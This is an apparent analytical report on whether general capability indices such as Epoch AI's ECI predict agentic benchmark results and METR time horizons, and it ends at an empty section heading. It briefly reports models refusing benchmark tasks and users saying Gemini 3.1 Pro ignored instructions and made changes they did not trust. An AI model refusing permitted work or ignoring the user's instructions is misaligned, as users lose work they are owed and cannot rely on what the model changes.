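*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a model was first trained on difficult reasoning tasks without any examples of tool use. After the same introductory agentic training, it did much worse than a Qwen model on most agentic benchmarks. Adding examples of tool use to the earlier training closed much of the gap. The model had evidently lacked practice with tools, which general reasoning and programming knowledge do not automatically provide.

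#### What coding agents learn

Success at coding tasks depends on more than writing correct code. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on artificial exercises such as locating a function or finding the other code it depends on. One model's score rose by 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. It also rose by 7.9 points on SWT-Bench Verified and 5.1 on Commit-0 Lite, so the skills helped with more than fixing issues. HumanEval doesn't test whether a model can navigate a large project.

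The Kimi experiment in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* points in the same direction. Before the extra training, the model's typical failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The model could write most of the code, but it would overlook a requirement, test only the cases it had already handled, break something that used to work or rely on an assumption it hadn't checked. One could reasonably count avoiding these mistakes as part of programming ability, but a definition that broad includes much of what makes a good agent, so it makes the hypothesis almost true by definition.

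### Agents outside software

Programming ability should explain success least well for agents that write little or no code. *MCP-Universe RL* includes a research agent that uses a search engine and a page reader, and another that uses applications' own tools for tasks such as updating a customer's record. These agents have to format their requests correctly, but that takes very little programming. A customer-service agent mostly needs to understand the customer and follow the company's policy.

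The evidence from correlations is mixed. Burnham's second component, which did not include the main software benchmarks, suggests that computer-use skill and programming skill can vary separately. In Zhu's data, tau²-Bench fell outside the main cluster, but its closest relative, tau³-Banking, was in the same cluster as the programming tests.

*AgentBoard* (2024) provides older experimental evidence that programming helps more widely. It found that training on code improved results on tool-use tasks, where agents have to write function calls, and on games that require planning. It also found that models trained specifically on agentic tasks did well. The models it tested were far weaker than today's, so they may have had more to gain from additional training on code.

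*SkyRL-Agent* comes closer to the experiment we would want. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on software tasks alone, expecting its skill with tools to carry over to other domains. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, did the reverse. They trained a larger Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as working with documents and spreadsheets, and included no software engineering. The table also gives results for a larger Nemotron model that Singhal and colleagues trained on 280 billion tokens of their full mixture:

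| Study and training data | Change on software benchmarks (points) | Change on other agentic benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *SkyRL-Agent*: software tasks | SWE-bench Verified +15.0; Terminal-Bench +2.5 | WebArena +1.2; BrowseComp-Plus +1.3 |
| Ritchie and colleagues: office tasks | SWE-Bench Pro +5.8 | Toolathlon +9.6; BFCL-V4 +3.5 |
| Singhal and colleagues: software data and agents' records | SWE-bench Verified +1.4; DeepSWE +4.0; SWE-bench Multilingual −1.1; SWE-bench Pro −2.1 | BrowseComp +3.0 |

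In the first experiment, the model got much better at fixing software issues but barely better at using websites (WebArena) or searching a collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus). On Terminal-Bench, it solved two more tasks out of 80. It took more turns on the search questions, 4.6 on average instead of 3.7, so a tendency to take more turns carried over from software work but didn't help much. This is the clearest evidence that a model can become a better coding agent without becoming a better agent in general, although it comes from one fairly small model.

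The office-work experiment is hard to explain if agentic skill comes only from programming. The training taught the model nothing specific about software projects, but its software score rose. Its behaviour on software tasks also improved. It ran a formal test in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and its changes added about 112 lines on average, down from 416. Ritchie and colleagues think it became better at keeping track of its goals and checking its work.

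The improvement was probably not due to chance in the final test. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed and, judging by the totals, failed about 35 that the original had solved. But Ritchie and colleagues trained only one model, once, and they work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They also first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have picked up general working habits. Better persistence or instruction following could also explain part of the gain.

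The BrowseComp result in the last row doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the mixture also included records of agents searching the web. Those records are a more obvious reason for an improvement at web search than repositories or logs. A comparison without the web search records would show whether the software data contributed anything.

None of these three studies tested customer service. A better experiment would give two copies of a model the same agentic training, but also train one on extra code and the other on an equal amount of different text. If programming ability explains agentic success in general, the copy trained on extra code should do better on tau-bench and OSWorld as well as on Terminal-Bench.

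Programming ability may not be what limits an agent, even when the agent can do everything through code. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* tested a coding agent on tasks in software that companies use to manage their operations. The agent completed simple tasks reliably but failed in characteristic ways on complex ones, where it had to translate business rules into the right actions in code.

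## Whether general indices predict time horizons

Programming also dominates METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, because most of METR's tasks involve software. Several people have nevertheless tried to predict horizons from a general index. METR usually needs at least a week or two to test a model, and it skips some models, whereas the ECI needs only four benchmark scores. If the ECI predicted horizons accurately for individual models, people could get estimates sooner and for models that METR skips.

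### Converting index points into hours

The usual method is to regress the logarithm of the horizon on the index:

log₂(horizon) = constant + index / k

Here k is the number of index points per doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI put k at roughly 5 when it launched the ECI, so ten extra points should multiply the horizon by four, and one extra point by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15.

Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page comparing that model with its rivals, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an ECI of 148 and a horizon of 2 hours 2 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro's ECI is 153. If five points double the horizon, Gemini 3 Pro's should be 4 hours 4 minutes, which is close to the 3 hours 44 minutes that METR measured. Starting from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has an ECI of 145 and a horizon of 39 minutes, gives a worse prediction. Eight points should multiply the horizon by 2^(8/5), or about 3, which puts Gemini 3 Pro at just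 under two hours. A regression fits many models at once, so it doesn't depend on a single starting point, but a line with this slope can't pass through both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rule predicts the overall pace of progress more accurately. At 14 ECI points a year, the top horizon should double 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. METR's original paper found a doubling time of 118 days, just under four months, for models released since 2024.

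The rule that time horizons double with every 5 ECI points fits the 2024 speed-up less well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the top ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October. If a doubling always took the same number of points, both measures should have accelerated by the same percentage at the same time. The dates and percentages are uncertain, but there is no strong reason to assume that a doubling always takes 5 points.

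### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict the horizons of three new models. According to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*, the prediction for GPT-5.2 was 3.5 hours, between those for the other two, and the regression had an R² of 0.92. METR's results put Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in the opposite order:

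| Model | Predicted from the ECI | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3 hours 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes, later 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second figure for Opus 4.5 comes from an expanded set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. In March 2026, METR also corrected a calculation error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even if the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Gemini 3 Pro's unchanged, Opus 4.5 would still be ahead, at about 4 hours 16 minutes.

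The prediction was about half the measured horizon for Opus 4.5 and about 30% too high for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither miss is surprising, because both the measured horizons and the ECI scores are uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs* gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that interval alone turns a prediction of 4.9 hours into a range from 3.5 to 9 hours.

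Opus 4.5 also did worse on some shorter tasks than on longer ones, succeeding on about a quarter of those that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that it may have done badly on the two-to-four-hour tasks because Anthropic avoids training its models for cybersecurity. A general index can't predict a weakness that happens to affect tasks of one length.

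### Why a high R² allows large errors

R² is 0.92 despite errors this large because it measures errors relative to the whole range of METR's horizons, which run from a few seconds for the oldest models to many hours for the newest.

Suppose that the models' horizons are spread evenly over twelve doublings, from 4 seconds to about four and a half hours. Their standard deviation is then 12/√12, or 3.5 doublings. An R² of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variance unexplained, so the standard deviation of the errors is

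3.5 × √0.08 = 0.98 doublings

A typical error is therefore close to a factor of two. The prediction would be off by more than that for about three models in ten. In nearly half of all pairs of models with the same index score, one horizon would be more than twice as long as the other. The same errors would reduce R² to about 0.26 among models whose predicted horizons spanned only two doublings, because of restriction of range.

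Models with similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can have quite different time horizons. *tdko's Shortform* gives horizons of 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. In Epoch AI's data, o3 scored 147.1 on the ECI and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with overlapping intervals. The 2.5-point gap predicts that o3's horizon would be about 1.4 times as long as Gemini's, but it was 2.3 times as long.

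*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even better fit, with an R² above 0.99 for a regression of METR's horizons on Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds results from internal benchmarks. But all the models on that index come from one company and probably had similar training, so the result is little evidence about comparisons between companies. The regression predicted a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. In May 2026, METR listed Opus 4.7 among the recent models for which it had no horizon, and 18.8 hours is above its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

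The regressions also don't show that conventional tests predict agentic performance, because the ECI includes software benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, that have a lot in common with METR's tasks. Time horizons can't enter the ECI directly, since they are measured in hours rather than scored between 0 and 1, but a stricter test would also leave out these similar benchmarks.

### A forecast that depended on one score

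In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published them. Few of the ECI's benchmarks had results for these models, so the forecaster added SWE-Bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a version of GDPval, then refitted the index on ten agentic or difficult reasoning benchmarks. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on this index for eight models, all released in 2025 after o3. More capable models received more weight, up to twice that of the least capable one, because the forecaster assumed new models would resemble them most.

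The two new models had scores on only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.3 Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The forecast still gave Opus 4.6 a much longer time horizon, mainly because it scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, the most difficult benchmark according to the index. GPT-5.3 Codex had no available ARC-AGI-2 score. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published only their most flattering results and guessed that the true horizons were closer together, at 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex.

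Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including another very high one on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting the index lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new results. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with a predicted horizon of 11 hours. The forecaster expected that to be too high as well, since Gemini 3 Pro's measured horizon had been 18.5% below its fitted value.

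METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to about 12. In March, after measuring both models, METR described Opus 4.6 as the leader, so the original forecast had ranked the two models correctly and the additional data reversed that ranking. One pair of models is too small a test to show that the extra scores made the method worse in general. But the forecast isn't a reliable way to choose between two models if its ranking of them can change when a third company releases a model.

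### Too few long tasks

METR's time horizon measurement of Opus 4.6 is also weak evidence, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or about 18 ECI points, which is more than a year of progress at the top of the index.

The interval is wide because the suite has too few hard tasks. None takes a person more than 30 hours. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated that 19 tasks take people longer than eight hours but had actual human times for only five. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 in at least one of six attempts, and four of them in all six. METR therefore had hardly any tasks beyond the model's 50% point.

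Different ways of analysing the same model can therefore give very different results:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | About 14.5 hours |
| After METR corrected its calculation | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Without the public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| With every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |

The third row mostly reflects a few tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully. METR asked Anthropic about this, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

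The last row is stranger, because better results shorten the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and to fit those failures, the curve has to decline slowly as tasks get longer, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without the failures, the curve could be steeper and would cross 50% sooner, but the 80% horizon would almost double, to more than two hours.

The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, which probably inflates the leading models' horizons. A rough correction reduced these horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

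Growth rates are more reliable than individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3 but leave their growth rate about the same. One untested possibility is that the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled than those who attempted the easier ones, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

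Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. According to a comment in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the existing human times took several researcher-years to collect and are still incomplete, and most tasks longer than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. Planned Obsolescence raises a more basic problem. People can usually divide a month-long software project into parts, so a model that can reliably handle 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects by splitting them up. Its horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in general capability, and a rule of five points per doubling would fail.

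### Unequal doublings

The regression treats every doubling of task length as an equal step, but some steps are easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, which is the same for every model:

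log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ of human time)

The curve relating ability to time horizon was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat region, a small improvement in ability could double a model's horizon several times, so a regression that includes models passing through this region will underestimate how many index points a doubling requires above 30 minutes. Predicting ability from the index first, then using the curve to convert ability into time, might work better.

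Nguyen and Fithian also confirmed METR's finding that the curves predict new results better when every model has the same slope. Once we know how well a model does on METR's tasks overall, separately estimating how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer helps little. That fits the idea that a single number describes most of the differences between models on these tasks, but it doesn't show that this number measures general capability.

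### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

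The old rule comes fairly close to this result. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 is 13 points above Gemini 3 Pro's, so its horizon should be about six times as long, or 23 hours. A 40-hour week is less than twice that. The ECI scores come from different dates and the horizons from different sets of tasks, so we shouldn't read much into either the agreement or the gap.

Some of the new tasks require judgement that a program can't check. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend or tell whether a general index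 would predict it.

Predicted horizons also seem far too long for everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives these real-work horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while work inside a company often depends on context that the model lacks.

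The gap has roughly tripled since June, which makes it harder to correct for than a constant gap would be. The same gain on the index may therefore add fewer doublings of the time horizon in real work than on METR's tasks. Alternatively, employees may give better models messier assignments, which would keep the measured horizon down even if the models were improving just as fast.

### Horizons in other domains

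METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For many of them, METR had only overall scores, not results for each task, so it assumed that success declined with task length at the same rate as in its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, these estimates were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

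| Domain | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop computers | 40 to 100 times shorter | About as fast |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, it could not calculate a meaningful horizon for videos, because models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones.

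Computer use is the most informative comparison for agents, since it requires many actions but isn't mainly programming. If its horizons were 50 times shorter than those for software, they were 5.6 doublings behind, or about 28 ECI points. That is two years of progress at 14 points a year, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use lagged by about two years. A general index could therefore predict horizons for both, but the regression would need a different constant for each. It might also need a different slope, since the number of points per doubling depends on the doubling time. At 14 points a year, it is 2.3 if horizons double every two months and 7 if they double every six.

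The lag may also be due largely to inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld's developers blamed for 75% of the failures they examined. But that may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen. METR had only these two benchmarks for computer use, and its data end in the first half of 2025, so the 50-fold gap can't be assumed to hold for current models.

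METR's trend lines include only models that set a new record in a domain. They show that the records rose together, but not whether a model with an unusually long software horizon for its release date also has an unusually long computer-use horizon.

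## Frontier models that do better or worse as agents than their general scores predict

METR measured a longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 than the ECI had predicted, and a shorter one for Gemini 3 Pro. A single difference could be chance. It is more likely to reflect something about the model if the model also differs from its predicted score in the same direction on other agentic benchmarks, and if the developer's next models do too.

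### Measuring a departure

A departure is a residual that is large compared with the uncertainty in both the agentic score and the general index.

Epoch AI's pages on individual models have enough data for a small example. Epoch AI lists ECI and SWE-bench Verified scores on its page for Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* add more. A straight line through six of these models rises by about 1.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified per ECI point:

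| Model | ECI | SWE-bench Verified | Predicted | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 | 58% | 62% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 148 | 71% | 67% | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 152 | 77% | 73% | +4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 73% | 74% | −1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156 | 76% | 79% | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | 79% | 79% | 0 |

Relative to the Gemini models, the Claude models did about six points better on average than the index implied. The table can't show whether Claude is unusually good or Gemini unusually bad, because residuals from a fitted line must add up to zero.

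Each SWE-bench score has a standard error of about two points, because the benchmark has only 500 tasks. The index adds much more uncertainty. In August 2026, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a 90% interval from 152.5 to 163.0, which corresponds to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified. With that much uncertainty, none of the six residuals is strong evidence by itself, but the intervals probably exaggerate the uncertainty about differences between models. Epoch AI defines GPT-5's score as 150 yet gives it an interval from 147.3 to 156.3, so part of the uncertainty seems to concern the scale as a whole.

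### Epoch AI's domain-specific index

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a more systematic way to find models that do better or worse in one domain than their general scores predict. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then finds the capability value that best fits a model's scores on that domain's benchmarks. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 therefore does better on mathematics benchmarks than its general score predicts.

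The five-point gap understates how uneven the model is, because the mathematics benchmarks also count towards its general score. Suppose they supply a third of the evidence, and the model scores 160 on them and 152.5 on everything else. Its general score would then be about 155, which is five points below its mathematics score, but its mathematics would be 7.5 points ahead of its other abilities.

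Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same pace as the general index, so these indices can't show whether models in general are improving faster at mathematics than at software. One developer's models can still move from below the general score to above it in a domain. Some domain scores are noisy, since a model needs results on only two benchmarks in the domain to get one.

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so a high cybersecurity score does much less to raise a model's general score than a high score in an area the index covers well. To fill this gap, Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity tests and fitted the whole index again.

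### Claude in software engineering and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' domain scores with their general ECI scores. Claude models have scored above their general ECI in software engineering in most generations, including recent ones. They have scored below it in mathematics, but the gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores and earlier models had larger gaps.

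Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 also suggest a narrowing gap. The next table compares four Claude models with the level expected of OpenAI models with the same ECI. The expected levels come from drawing straight lines between GPT-5 Pro (an ECI of 151 and a score of 20%), a version of GPT-5.2 (157 and 46%) and a version of GPT-5.5 (163 and 78%). The scores are from Epoch AI's page for Opus 4.5, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*:

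| Model | ECI | FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI models at the same ECI | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 152 | 5% | 24% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | 27% | 42% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 157 | 32% | 46% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 160 | 56% | 62% | 6 |

Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so the last gap could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same ECI as Opus 4.6, also scored 27%, so part of the gap reflects OpenAI's strength in mathematics.

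Software engineering is only one kind of agentic work, and Claude has also done well on others. Claude Opus 5 had an ECI of 159, two points below Claude Fable 5, but matched it on software benchmarks, according to Smol AI. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* puts Opus 5 first, with 43.5%, on a test of work in fields such as banking, consulting and law. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the model also led AutomationBench, a test of automating computer tasks, with 26.2%. Good results on several benchmarks are better evidence than any one score that Opus 5 is stronger as an agent than its ECI predicts, although a model two points from the top of the index would probably lead a few benchmarks anyway.

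### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's models look like the opposite case on some benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's ECI was five points above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 148, but it scored 40% on GDPval and Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an ECI of 145, scored 23%. A straight line between the two Gemini models gives 29% at Sonnet 4.5's ECI, about 14 points below Sonnet 4.5's actual score. On the Remote Labor Index, Gemini 3 Pro completed 1% of the projects and Sonnet 4.5 completed 2%, but both rates are so close to zero that the difference is almost no evidence of which is the better agent.

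In METR's results, however, Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon was nearly twice as long as Sonnet 4.5's, about what a five-point lead on the index implies.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had more uneven results. It ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index with 57 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (53), GPT-5.2 (51) and the open-weight model GLM-5 (50). Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the model led six of the index's ten tests but trailed those three models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the company's version of GDPval. *Gemini Takes the Lead* lists GDPval scores of 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45% for GLM-5 and 57% for Sonnet 4.6.

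The gap was wider still on MirrorCode, a software-engineering benchmark from Epoch AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33%, although both have an ECI of 156. They were only three points apart on SWE-bench Verified, where the highest score in Epoch AI's data is 83% and leading models have less room to differ.

But one of the six tests that Gemini 3.1 Pro led, Terminal-Bench Hard, was agentic. It scored 54%, slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.6. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, it also took the lead on APEX-Agents when it came out and completed five tasks that no earlier model had managed. A general weakness at agentic work should have shown up on these tests too.

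The difference may be related to how the benchmarks score the work. GDPval's judges compare finished documents, so presentation can affect the result, while Terminal-Bench automatically checks whether the task was completed. That wouldn't explain the MirrorCode result, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on some agentic tasks than its general score suggests, but the results don't show that it is a poor agent overall.

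### GLM-5 and other open-weight models

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better on GDPval than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite having a lower ECI. In Epoch AI's August data, GLM-5 scored 146.5 on the index and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1, and their intervals did not overlap. That gap is equivalent to about seven months of progress at the top of the index.

This is a single benchmark, and other evidence suggests that open-weight models do worse in practice than their scores imply. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

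Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the ECI would overrate them. This would help explain poor results on unfamiliar office work, but not why GLM-5 did better on GDPval than a model with a much higher ECI, unless Z.ai had prepared it specifically for that kind of task.

### The models of autumn 2026

Claude still had an advantage in software in the autumn. In Lee's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points above its general ECI in software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra scored two points below its own. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the October index and 171 in cybersecurity.

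GPT-6 Astra looks better or worse as an agent than its general score predicts, depending on which general score one uses. Astra ranks above Fable 5.1 on the ECI but was five points behind it on the general index from Artificial Analysis (2026). It also trailed on that company's index of coding agents, by 67 to 70, but led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the company's version of AutomationBench. Astra therefore looks weak at agentic coding relative to its ECI score, but strong on several agentic tests relative to its score on the Artificial Analysis general index.

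*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., November 2026) reports results from a much harder agentic benchmark. GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. These two models also have the highest ECI scores. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the benchmark came out at the start of November.

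Kan and colleagues describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering despite its overall lead. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness on Epoch AI's index, so the weakness has appeared in successive models and on different benchmarks. This suggests that a model can lead on a broad set of agentic tasks without being the best at software engineering.

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% on GDPx and Gemini 4 Neon 10.1%. How large a shortfall this is in ECI points depends on how steeply GDPx scores rise with capability, which is unknown. The difference between 19.3% and 10.9% would correspond to about three ECI points if GDPx were as steep as ARC-AGI, and to eight or nine if it were as shallow as WeirdML. Another model in the series, Gemini 4 Argon, was three points behind the leaders on the October index, so Carbon's result may be no worse than a general index would predict.

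The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about the same as Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. But none of the Chinese models on GDPx scored higher than Neon's 10.1%. GDPx, the harder benchmark, therefore gives less reason to think open-weight models have caught up as agents.

Claude's gap in mathematics has clearly shrunk since 2025, and its advantage in software has lasted. The evidence doesn't show a trend for Gemini or the open-weight models, because the 2026 comparisons use different benchmarks from the earlier ones.

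### Training, reporting and contamination

The most natural explanation for Claude's profile is that Anthropic focused its training on certain skills. This fits Burnham's view that Anthropic deliberately emphasised computer use, and it would explain why the advantage in software has lasted through many releases. The mathematics gap would then have narrowed because Anthropic put more work into mathematics. Outsiders can't check this directly, since developers rarely disclose what they train on.

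A model can seem better as an agent than its general scores predict if its developer publishes only its best agentic scores. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra calls it "the best model for software engineering to date", but it ranks below Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's software index. The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval score for Astra and highlighted the higher of two ARC-AGI-3 results, which came from different test setups. But selective reporting can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's low GDPval score, because Artificial Analysis ran that test itself.

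Contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data, could raise a model's general score without making it a better agent. It may have raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's general score, but at least part of that high score must come from real ability, because the model also scored 18% on CritPt, whose physics problems are unpublished. The next model was more than five points behind.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Claude Fable 5 declined 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's rank on several tests fell significantly when refusals counted as failures. Safety filters lowered some models' GDPx scores in the same way. Kan and colleagues think Neon came first in biology partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more of the tasks.

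### Working style

Two models with the same knowledge may approach a task differently. thezvi quotes several users who found Gemini 3.1 Pro very clever but hard to work with. They complained that it started coding without asking for context, ignored instructions or made changes they didn't trust. These are anecdotes from people who chose to post about the model, but they describe failings that a single-answer test wouldn't detect.

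In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured agents' working style from a sample of 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. They used a language model to label what the agent was doing at each step, and also analysed the agents' word choice. After adjusting for differences between tasks and scaffolds, they kept 79 features that were stable for each model and differed between models. Factor analysis reduced these to six traits.

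The most relevant trait is planfulness. A planful model writes out its next action at almost every step and plans again after checking a result. A less planful one may plan once at the start, then run long batches of commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini were the least.

Planfulness was the only trait with a significant positive correlation with success (0.38), which corresponds to about 14% of the variance in success. This correlation can't establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that planfulness directly aids success, because newer models were also more planful (0.42) and tend to succeed more often for many reasons. If release date correlated at 0.6 with success, the correlation between planfulness and success among models released at the same time would be only about 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero with 80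 models. The success rates also weren't adjusted for task difficulty, so a model that attempted easier tasks would look more successful.

The study doesn't explain the Gemini results either. Gemini 3 Pro stood out for its use of words such as "never" and "always", which did not correlate significantly with success. Almost every OpenAI model showed less planning than average, yet an OpenAI model now leads GDPx. Some developers hide much of their models' reasoning, so a model may make plans that never appear in the records.

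Zhao and colleagues compared the traits with success itself. To test whether working style explains departures from the general index, they would need to compare planfulness with the residuals, which would show whether the more planful of two models with the same ECI tends to be the better agent.

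## How scaffolds and unreliable scores affect the comparison

An agent can score higher than its model's general capability predicts because of a well-suited scaffold or because of luck. Neither advantage comes from the model, but both weaken the correlation between general capability and agentic scores. A weak correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agentic skill is a separate ability.

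### The same model in different scaffolds

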